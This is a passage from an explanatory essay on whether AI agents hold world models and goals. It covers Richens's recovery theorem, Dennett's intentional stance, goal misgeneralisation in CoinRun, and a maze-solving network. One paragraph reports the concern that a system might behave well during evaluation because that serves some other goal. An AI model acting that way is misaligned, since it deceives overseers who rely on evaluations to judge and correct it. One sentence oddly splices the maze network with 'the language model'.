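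The slippery corridor shows how the recovery works. A step right from cell 3 succeeds with probability 0.9, but the engineer doesn't know this. She gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can step left first and then succeed at most k times in its next ten attempts at the slippery step, or it can step right first and then succeed more than k times. Its first step shows which of these it is more likely to achieve. With k = 8, the chance of at most eight successes is 0.26, so an ideal robot starts to the right. With k = 9, the chance of at most nine is 0.65, so it starts to the left. Because the robot switches at nine out of ten, the engineer can infer that the probability is close to 0.9.

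For a true probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.045. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 would give an estimate within about 0.13 of the true value. The proof uses only a small selection of the possible goals, but the agent has to handle goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

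In a test with 20 states and five actions, trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result weakens Brooks's argument that an agent can use the world as its own best model. It doesn't show that agents store goals, because the engineer supplies every goal in the procedure. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, although no part of it predicts the next state. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes the information needed for that prediction.

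Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions and questioned others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that always takes the same action for a given state and goal will fall short of any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore checks one transition at a time. A robot might know exactly how slippery cell 3 is and nothing about cell 1, which wouldn't matter if its errands never took it there.

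### Is a goal a structure or a description?

These studies look for a goal inside the agent, which may be the wrong place according to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His "intentional stance" means treating a system as a rational agent, attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. For Dennett, if this predicts the system's behaviour well, the system has those goals in the sense that matters, whatever its mechanism. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues built on this idea with a measure of goal-directedness. As Arghal and colleagues describe it, the measure depends on how well a proposed utility function, which rates outcomes, predicts what the agent does.

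Langosco and colleagues use a similar comparison in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. They ask whether an "agent" description, in which the system pursues some reward, predicts its behaviour better than a "device" description, in which it follows some policy. Suppose a robot in a row of five cells steps right from each of cells 1 to 4. A device whose step in each cell is equally likely to be left or right would produce this pattern with probability (½)⁴, or 0.0625. An agent heading for one of the five cells, each equally likely, would produce it with probability 0.2, because only cell 5 fits. The agent description therefore predicts the behaviour better. If the robot had stepped right from cells 1 and 3 and left from cells 2 and 4, no destination would fit, and the device description would predict the behaviour better.

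By this standard, the table robot has a goal even though it doesn't store one. This result also depends on the starting assumptions. If there were 20 equally likely goals and only one of them fit, the agent description would score 0.05, which is lower than the competing description's score.

The best argument for treating goals as descriptions is that they can predict behavior without any knowledge of the mechanism. "It will run to the right-hand end" was a useful prediction about the CoinRun agent before anyone had examined the network's internals. The same description can also apply to a planner, a neural network and an animal, which may have no internal part in common. Even within one network, a goal may be spread over so many parts that it is a single thing only in the description. The maze network tracked cheese through more than the 11 channels, and no edit to a single layer redirected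 the language model.

Researchers who look for goal structures inside networks reply that it is too easy to describe a system as having goals. Richens and colleagues point out that someone could assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts purely at random. Several goals may also fit everything an agent has done so far but lead to different actions later, as the two explanations of CoinRun did. Mistakes are hard to interpret from behavior alone, because an agent with the right goal and a wrong map can look like an agent with the wrong goal. Arghal and colleagues add that a system might behave well during an evaluation because doing so serves some other goal. Knowing the internal structure would help in all these cases, and would also help an engineer see what to change.

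The maze network poses a problem both for those who look for goals in activations and for those who infer them from behavior. It sometimes didn't go to the cheese, and editing an activation sometimes failed to redirect it, so reading the cheese channels isn't enough to predict where it will go. A description based only on its walks to the corner would also be incomplete, because the network turns aside for nearby cheese. Mini and colleagues could predict many of its choices from distances in the maze, but they needed the channels to redirect it.
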